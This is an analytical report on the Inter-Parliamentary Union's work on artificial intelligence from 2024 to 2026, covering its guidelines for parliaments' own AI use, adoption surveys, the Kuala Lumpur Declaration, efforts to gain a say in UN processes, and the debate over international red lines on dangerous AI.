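The IPU's most detailed practical work is on parliaments' own use of AI, a side issue in the resolution. Its Centre for Innovation in Parliament published the Guidelines for AI in parliaments in December 2024 with the Parliamentary Data Science Hub, a network of parliamentary officials who work on data and AI. The guidelines came out two months after the resolution, so much of the drafting probably came before it.

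The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, part of the Guidelines, recommends a step-by-step approach based on risk. A parliament should first try AI in a closed "lab environment", on tasks such as summarising texts or recording debates, and should be extremely cautious about putting it into core legislative systems. Experts should check what the AI produces, and the parliament should be able to explain and audit the whole system.

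The Guidelines reserve deliberation and decisions for people, on the grounds that current AI cannot match the judgement political work requires. That argument will weaken as AI improves. A more durable one is that voters can remove an MP who makes a bad decision, but not an AI model.

The same document contains four checklists for senior managers:

| Checklist | Main items |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Adopt a governance framework; make AI use transparent; tell the public about it; test systems for bias |
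| Matters specific to parliaments | Keep human oversight of AI-assisted lawmaking; set rules for disclosing AI use; give everyone in parliament fair access |
| Operations | Review existing procedures; secure the systems; train MPs and staff; check data quality; plan for changes to jobs |
| Reducing risk | Create a safe place to experiment; adopt AI in stages; adapt the Guidelines to local needs; work with other parliaments and experts |

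The item on fair access matters more in a parliament than in most workplaces. If the governing party had better research tools than the opposition, AI would give it a political advantage. The IPU's two-page summary for MPs, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, also tells members to oversee how their institution introduces AI rather than leave this to the IT department.

Alongside the Guidelines, the IPU published a set of use cases, each describing how a particular system should work. They cover drafting bills and amendments, producing verbatim reports and subtitles, analysing public submissions, and cybersecurity, according to BGIPU's *New IPU tools to harness the potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Parliaments also send in case studies of what they have built. Unbias the News, a journalism organisation, counted 72 of these in July 2025, from eight countries and the EU. Only seven, from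 Bahrain, Brazil and Italy, were about public engagement.

### Sorting public submissions: an example

Suppose a committee receives 20,000 comments on a bill and wants AI to group them by argument. A parliament that followed the IPU advice might proceed like this:

1. Staff list what could go wrong. The comments contain personal data, and the software might overlook minority views or misread people who write in an unusual way.
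2. They test the system in isolation, for instance on an old consultation that officials have already read and sorted by hand, and compare the results.
3. They decide who will check the output. Officials read a sample of the original comments against the AI's categories, and the system keeps records for a later audit.
4. They run a small pilot on a live bill, tell the public that AI is sorting the comments, and give every party the same results.
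5. If the pilot works, they extend it to other committees and keep reviewing its accuracy.

The third step is the hardest to get right. A summary can describe the overall balance of opinion accurately and still omit the one comment in which someone spotted a drafting error. That comment may be more useful than the totals to a committee trying to improve a bill, and reading a small sample will probably not reveal that it is missing.

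Brazil's Chamber of Deputies already uses AI to analyse citizens' opinions on bills and group the main arguments for and against them (IPU). Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, said at the May 2026 webinar that her parliament was turning to AI to manage large volumes of public submissions.

### The earlier British guidelines and the maturity framework

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, had published guidelines with the same title in July 2024. WFD's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) contains 40 guidelines, each with a rationale, any known examples and advice on putting it into practice. This format suits a reader with a specific question. The IPU's version is easier to use for planning because it has checklists for managers and use cases for developers. The WFD guidelines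 came out three months before the resolution, so parliaments would have had this kind of guidance even without the resolution. The IPU recommended the WFD guidelines to delegates in 2025.

In November 2025 the IPU launched the Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments, which parliaments can use to rate their own progress. It covers governance, technical capability, organisational capability and democratic impact, according to *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, an account of the launch conference by Blythyn and Price, two members of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd. In a poll at the conference, no parliament placed itself in either of the top two categories, and most said they were at an early stage. There are a few signs that parliaments use the framework. Lotriet described efforts to apply it in South Africa, and Blythyn and Price recommended that the Senedd consider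 measuring itself against it.

### How many parliaments use AI

The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report* is the main source of figures on technology in parliaments. The 2026 edition draws on data from 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, plus two supranational parliaments (IPU). In its preliminary results, 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). The figure was 29% in the 2024 edition, which surveyed 115 chambers in 86 countries, and 10% in 2020.

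Parliaments reported these figures themselves, and those that responded may be more interested in technology than the rest. "Using AI" can also mean anything from one transcription tool to a system that serves every member. Still, a rise from 29% to 88% in two years is too large for these problems alone to explain.

The rise comes more from the spread of commercial AI tools than from the Guidelines. Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 reported that AI use was growing faster than the rules for it. Much of the use was informal and undeclared, with staff and MPs choosing tools that their institution had not approved (IPU). The Guidelines recommend nearly the opposite, that a parliament set rules and test a system before people rely on it.

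The officials in Rome said the main obstacle was a shortage of skills and staff time, more than a shortage of money. Very few parliaments had created jobs dedicated to AI. Several had found that offering staff an approved tool worked better than trying to ban unapproved ones. One parliament had lost access to a commercial model with little warning, and the meeting advised others to identify the suppliers they depend on and plan for disruption.

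Some parliaments are exceptions to the general disorder. According to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 25*, Indonesia's House of Representatives put governance and data in order before it deployed AI, and Bahrain's Council of Representatives obtained certification under an international standard for managing AI. The Guidelines probably help most in parliaments like these, which have the staff and the will to follow them.

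The 88% figure is also a poor measure of whether the resolution is working, because most of the resolution is about protecting people from harmful AI outside parliament. A legislature can use AI to transcribe its debates without passing any laws on AI. Using AI may help indirectly, since MPs who use it should find it easier to question ministers and companies about it, but the IPU has not published evidence that heavier users regulate it better.

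### From Tashkent to Kuala Lumpur

The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights set aside three hours for the resolution in Tashkent on 8 April 2025. The IPU's background note, *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), outlined one-hour discussions of what parliaments had done since October, international cooperation and AI in parliaments. It said that many parliaments had "intensified regulatory approaches" since the resolution, but named none.

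That October the Assembly in Geneva held a special accountability segment on how members carry out IPU resolutions and decisions, and a workshop on parliamentary action on AI (IPU (2025)). The segment was not specific to AI. Delegations can use such sessions to report what their parliaments have done, but the IPU cannot penalise a parliament that has done nothing.

The most substantial follow-up came from a conference in Kuala Lumpur on 28–30 November 2025. The IPU organised it with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme. The participants, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries, agreed on 13 recommendations for carrying out the resolution. The IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) improves on the resolution in several places:

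- It covers elections, which the resolution never mentions. Recommendation 2 asks parliaments to bring political parties together to agree on rules for AI in politics, including in campaigns and in simulations of politicians.
- Recommendation 6 asks for parliamentary bodies with a mandate to scrutinise how AI is developed and used, a stronger role than the resolution gives its "specialized bodies".
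- Recommendation 7 starts from existing law. It asks parliaments to review their rules on data protection, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity and to find the gaps.

Some of the declaration's language closely follows Chungong's speeches, but participants also changed the text. Recommendation 13 proposes that parliaments and international organisations design a shared AI platform, with a common core that each country can adapt. Blythyn and Price say this idea was not in the first draft and that the organisers added it at the Welsh delegation's request. A shared platform would help small parliaments that cannot build their own tools, but the declaration does not provide the money or the owner it would need.

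The declaration has less authority than the resolution because it comes from conference participants, not from delegations voting in the Assembly. But unlike the resolution, it sets deadlines. Every parliament was to report its progress by 1 June 2026, and the organisers were to publish a status report by 1 August. No such report appears to be public. If the organisers did not produce one, they missed the best chance so far to find out what parliaments had done in response.

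### The 2026 motion and the guide on children's rights

The committee returned to AI in Istanbul on 18 April 2026 and adopted a motion. It is a committee document, which the IPU (2026) lists separately from the resolutions that the full Assembly adopted. The motion makes four requests of member parliaments:

- carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, starting with the areas that are most urgent at home;
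- name MPs and staff to take part in exchanges on AI policy and keep in regular contact with the IPU secretariat;
- take part in UN and other international work on AI governance;
- give members and staff access to independent expertise and continuous training, and use AI responsibly.

The second request is modest but sensible, because a named contact in each parliament would make the tracker more accurate and give the IPU someone to ask about progress. The motion does not repeat the June deadline, though it was only six weeks away.

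The motion also says that more than 60 parliaments have taken "significant action" on AI (IPU). That figure is close to the number of countries on the tracker, where a seminar or a parliamentary question can be enough for an entry. A safer claim is that more than 60 parliaments have paid some attention to AI and fewer have passed laws.

A month later the IPU began a series of webinars to help parliaments carry out the resolution, the declaration and the motion. The first compared AI oversight in South Africa, which relies on an existing committee for communications and digital technology, with that in Ireland, which has a special committee that examines AI across all government departments. Ali Ahmed, from Kenya's parliament, asked how to avoid both legislating too early, while AI is still changing, and waiting too long. Participants suggested starting from existing law, holding inquiries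 before drafting, and building flexibility into any new act (IPU). This advice is more practical than anything in the resolution, and it came largely from MPs with direct experience.

The motion had also welcomed a joint statement on AI and children's rights by more than 50 international organisations. In October 2026 the IPU published *Protecting children's rights in the age of AI*, an action guide for parliaments on how to develop, deploy and regulate AI with children in mind. Argentina's and Ecuador's parliaments had already received bills in March 2026 on platforms that profile children or try to keep them hooked, and an Indian parliamentary committee had that month proposed assessing how AI systems affect children's rights (IPU). In these countries the guide can help improve bills already under discussion. It could have more influence in parliaments that have not started, but it is too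 recent to judge.

### Who cites the resolution

Kenya has the clearest written record of follow-up. Its delegation to Kuala Lumpur submitted a report in February 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes the 2024 resolution as a key reference at the conference, urges both houses to carry out the recommendations and reproduces the declaration in full.

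The conference probably did not start Kenya's work on AI. The National Assembly had called for a regulatory framework five months before the delegates flew to Malaysia, and the Senate took up its AI bill the month the delegates reported. The recommendations might still affect how the two houses amend that bill or oversee the regulator it would create.

Similarly, in the Welsh report, Blythyn and Price want the Senedd to use the conference's recommendations when it examines AI in public services, but the Senedd already had an internal group on AI governance and was testing AI tools. In both countries, the IPU's work gave politicians who were interested in AI a list of things to ask for.

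The IPU's data has had some influence. In March 2025 members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which brings together MPs from across the continent, proposed a resolution on how parliaments use AI. PACE's *Use of artificial intelligence by parliaments* (2025) begins its argument with the IPU's finding that almost a third of parliaments were using the technology.

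## Whether parliaments gain a say in UN processes and in limits on dangerous AI

Paragraph 24 of the 2024 resolution invites the IPU "to explore modalities of providing a parliamentary input" to multilateral organisations' work on AI. The text, which Rempel Garner and Lugangira steered through committee, gives as its one reason that parliaments are crucial to carrying out what governments agree internationally. The request is cautious, and the IPU has done more than the few speeches that would have met it, but it still has no formal part in UN decisions on AI. In the autumn of 2026 it also took up the harder question of whether some kinds of AI are too dangerous to allow.

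### The argument about implementation

In March 2024, seven months before the resolution, the co-rapporteurs, Rempel Garner and Lugangira, sent written comments on the IPU's behalf to the AI advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up. By their own summary, they argued that parliaments connect international principles to people's lives, but that governments too often negotiate without properly consulting them, and that "implementation gaps" are the logical result. The co-rapporteurs asked the advisory body to insist on a role for parliaments at national, regional and international level.

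A government might promise at the UN that independent auditors will check the AI its agencies use, but the audits would need a statute and a budget from a legislature that can refuse. If MPs first hear of the promise when the bill arrives, they may cut it back or not pass it. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after the United States had signed it.

But many governments have a majority in parliament and can pass what they like, and some parliaments approve whatever they receive. In those countries, promises on AI are more likely to fail for lack of money, expertise or will. The argument is strongest where the legislature is independent of the executive. The most important example for AI is the United States, whose Congress is not an IPU member.

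There is also a good case against giving parliaments a say at the UN. States negotiate there, and most constitutions leave foreign policy to the executive. The IPU is an observer at the General Assembly, so it can speak and circulate documents but has no vote. A parliament that wants to influence a UN text can press its own government instead. Denmark's parliament does this on EU business through its European Affairs Committee, which gives ministers a negotiating mandate before important meetings. MPs with that kind of power have little need to work through the IPU. The IPU would also have to speak for 184 parliaments, and the 2024 negotiations showed how much a text loses when all of them have to agree.

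These objections seem right about parliaments' influence over the text, but weaker about their access to information. Few small parliaments have staff who follow UN talks on AI, and MPs cannot question a minister about talks they do not know about. The IPU could tell MPs what is being discussed early enough for them to question ministers. This would be less visible than a seat at the UN, but it would use powers that parliaments already have.

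### The advisory body and the Pact for the Future

The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its seven recommendations include a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a network for building skills. None creates a role for parliaments, so the co-rapporteurs' main request seems to have failed.

The IPU did better with the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that governments adopted at a UN summit the same month. According to the IPU record, Chungong told the October 2024 Assembly that the Pact clearly committed the UN to working with national parliaments through the IPU. The Pact promises deeper engagement with parliaments, including in intergovernmental processes, but links this to maintaining parliamentary support for implementing UN agreements. It reflects the half of the co-rapporteurs' argument that suits governments,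 that parliaments help deliver results, but says much less about consulting parliaments first. The promise is also general and does not reserve a place for parliaments in talks on AI.

The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, contained the decision to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue became the IPU's main target.

### The Internet Governance Forum and the India summit

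The IPU's most established channel is the parliamentary track, begun in 2019, at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The IGF secretariat and the UN's economic and social department run it with the IPU and the host country's parliament. MPs meet for several sessions, talk to technical experts and companies, and produce a joint text on what parliaments should do. As an organiser, the IPU can influence the agenda and the choice of speakers. But the forum has no power to make rules, so the joint text is only advice.

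The IPU also holds AI sessions in the forum's general programme, including one at the 2025 forum in Norway on what parliaments had learned from regulating AI. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* reports that participants noted AI had no international law comparable to the frameworks on cybersecurity, and that all the panellists stressed the need to educate MPs, officials and the public. MPs drafting bills can learn from such sessions, but governments don't have to respond to them.

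Governments also make promises at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and are held outside the UN. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Chungong spoke in a session on AI and democracy and said that parliaments were pivotal to holding governments accountable for the commitments they make at such summits. Digital Watch's *AI for Democracy* lists Om Birla, the Speaker of India's lower house, among the other speakers.

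Six months after a summit, an MP can ask what the government has done about each promise. This may be the most workable idea in the IPU's campaign, because MPs need nobody's permission to do it. The IPU could help by sending every parliament a list of what its government endorsed, though it does not seem to have done so.

### The Global Dialogue and the Geneva week

The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. In a speech there, *Contribution à la réunion informelle multipartite de haut niveau*, Chungong (2025) appealed for parliaments to take part. He conceded that MPs are not technical experts, but argued that they write the laws, balance conflicting interests every day and have to listen to citizens' hopes and fears.

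The Dialogue first met on 6 July 2026 in Geneva. Two other UN events took place the same week: the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, which follows up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. IPU (2026) reported that it had brought parliaments "into the heart of global AI talks". What it did was more modest:

- **Global Dialogue:** The IPU co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight. Speakers described Jordan's set of legal instruments on AI, a Romanian proposal for a parliamentary AI committee, and Britain's use of its existing committees and cross-party groups.
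- **AI for Good:** It held a panel on how parliaments shape, fund and oversee national AI strategies. One example was Jordan's use of AI to tackle water scarcity. Speakers also said that many parliaments, especially in the Global South, need more technical advice and research support.
- **WSIS Forum:** MPs discussed comprehensive AI laws, children's rights and the capacity of poorer parliaments.

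None of these was a formal role. At a side event the hosts choose the speakers, and governments need not attend or reply. The IPU matched its event to one of the Dialogue's official themes (transparency, accountability and human oversight), which may have helped it find an audience. In its account, the IPU does not mention any effect on what governments said or concluded.

*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026), a preview of the Dialogue, listed the participants as governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Parliaments do not fit any of these groups well. They belong to the state but not to the government, so at a UN meeting they can easily end up as one more "stakeholder", alongside the companies they are supposed to regulate.

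Parliaments could gain a modest formal role. The IPU already holds an annual parliamentary hearing at UN headquarters with the President of the General Assembly. It could devote one to AI shortly before each Dialogue and ask the Dialogue's chairs to include the results in their summary. This would need goodwill from governments and from the UN's leadership, which is about to change because Guterres is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

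Paragraph 24 gave the task to the IPU, whereas the committee's motion of April 2026 asks parliaments themselves to engage with UN processes and make sure their views are represented (IPU). That is closer to the Danish approach and probably more promising. The IPU's next such event is a parliamentary session on AI, which it will hold with the UN Youth Office at the first UN Youth Townhall in Heidelberg on 8 December 2026.

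### The turn to extreme risks

Until 2026 the IPU mostly mentioned catastrophic risks in passing. Then, within about a month, it produced an opinion piece, an issue brief and a webinar on them. The opinion piece, "AI urgently requires democratic leadership", is a joint statement published on 29 September. Its signatories include Ackson (then still President), Filip, and Hasni Mohammad, who presides over the IPU's committee on peace and security (BGIPU, 2026). The issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, and the webinar followed in October. Dick was scheduled to open the webinar, so the IPU's interest in the subject has survived the change of President.

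The IPU programme for the webinar names four dangers, which it attributes to independent expert assessments:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the systems that control nuclear weapons;
- help for non-experts who want to develop biological or chemical weapons;
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes;
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

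No delegation had raised loss of control in its written amendments to the 2024 resolution, so including the topic on this list is a change.

A national parliament can do much more about some of the four dangers than others. Almost any country can make biological weapons harder to build, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Parliaments can also strengthen election law against mass manipulation. But only nuclear-armed states can secure nuclear command systems, and keeping control of the most advanced AI depends mainly on a few companies in a few countries. On those two dangers, most parliaments can do little except push their governments towards an international agreement.

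According to the IPU, the brief sets out practical steps that lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and to support public safety. According to the webinar programme, parliaments should draw attention to unacceptable risks, involve the public, help build agreement across political and regional divides, and prompt urgent action at home and abroad. An MP could begin with a hearing at which developers and security agencies explain which dangers they test for and what they have found. The MP might then ask the minister, on the record, which limits the government would support in a treaty.

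The IPU argues that elected bodies should be involved because the limit of acceptable risk is "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept". Specialists can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a pathogen, but whether faster medical research justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster depends on what people value and who would bear the loss. Companies often decide this for everyone when they release a model. This part of the argument is convincing because parliaments already make comparable decisions about nuclear power and medicines, with expert advice.

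A national vote is a weaker basis for accepting a risk once that risk crosses a border. If a model built in California could help someone start an epidemic in Kenya, a vote in Congress would not show what Kenyans are willing to accept, and Kenya's parliament could not stop the model's release. This is a good argument for an international agreement, but it also means that national votes alone cannot make a global limit legitimate. If each society may judge for itself which risks to accept, one may accept a risk that the others want to ban.

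### The dispute over red lines

A red line is an absolute ban on building or using an AI system for a particular purpose or with a particular capability. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its more than 200 signatories include ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The article predicted that the campaign would be difficult. No agreement appears close, with less than a month until the deadline.

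Supporters of a binding agreement argue that time is short, because human control over AI may become harder to maintain within a few years. They also want the same thresholds to apply to all developers of advanced AI, because otherwise a company that stops at a dangerous point may lose business to one that carries on. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

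The chemical weapons ban is an encouraging precedent because inspectors check that states comply with it. Inspectors can count shells and watch workers destroy them, but a dangerous AI capability may emerge in training without anyone intending it, and a copy of a model is easy to hide. The Global Call asks for red lines that are "clear and verifiable". That standard will be hardest to meet for loss of control, because there is no agreed test for it.

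One argument for flexible national rules is that treaties take years to negotiate and amend, while AI changes within months, and that a parliament can correct its own mistakes more easily than those in a treaty. The preamble of the 2024 resolution gives this view some support. It includes statements that countries may be able to adapt existing laws and that any initiative to regulate AI should recognise national sovereignty. But it also includes concerns about the lack of a "globally agreed upon framework" and the slow pace of work on one (Rempel Garner and Lugangira).

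National rules make sense for harms that stay within a country, such as discrimination by a welfare algorithm, but even the strictest national law gives little protection from a pandemic engineered with an AI system that was built in a country with lax laws.

Other critics object to the emphasis on extreme risks. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a group of civil society organisations argued in Le Monde (2025) that AI, as it is now developing, perpetuates discrimination, worsens inequality, destroys the planet and feeds a system of global exploitation. They contrasted these harms with an exclusive focus on possible future risks. Campaigners in the Global South may also have different priorities when they discuss red lines. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), a brief from the Indian organisation IT for Change, covers markets, labour, climate and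 democracy, of which only democracy clearly overlaps with the IPU's four dangers.

The objection has some force, because the IPU has limited staff and MPs have limited time. But the IPU does not seem to have stopped working on present harms. It published its guide on children's rights in the same month as the brief. The two agendas also need some of the same tools, such as powers to make companies disclose what they know and public agencies that can test AI systems.

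### What the IPU and its members have endorsed

The IPU favours limits on AI but does not seem to have endorsed the Global Call or any particular set of red lines. The title of its webinar refers to the parliamentary role "in setting limits", which implies that limits are needed. However, the programme attributes the belief that some AI is too dangerous to permit to "a growing body of scientific and political opinion", and describes the Call without saying that the IPU supports it. The opinion piece argues that society should decide democratically which boundaries AI must respect, which leaves open where they should lie.

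The speakers listed for the webinar included several legislators with experience of regulating AI. Among them were Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who was co-sponsoring a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI (IPU). Trahan's participation gives the IPU some contact with Congress. But the list included no AI company and no legislator from Africa or Asia, so people could learn little from the event about whether China or India would accept a binding ban.

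Parliamentarians gave red lines their clearest support at the Kuala Lumpur conference, where participants called on all stakeholders to agree on them. Chungong repeated the call in the opinion piece for the India summit. The IPU Assembly, however, does not appear to have voted on red lines. Neither the 2024 resolution nor the committee's April 2026 motion mentions them, although the motion welcomes the Kuala Lumpur Declaration. The Assembly came closest with its March 2024 resolution on autonomous weapon systems, which covers only part of the subject.

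If the Assembly does vote, delegations could probably agree that AI must not help terrorists make nerve gas, since no government would want to defend that. A ban on mass manipulation would be harder to agree on because some members' governments practise it. Inspections would also be harder, because the states with the most advanced AI would have to allow them in their own laboratories.
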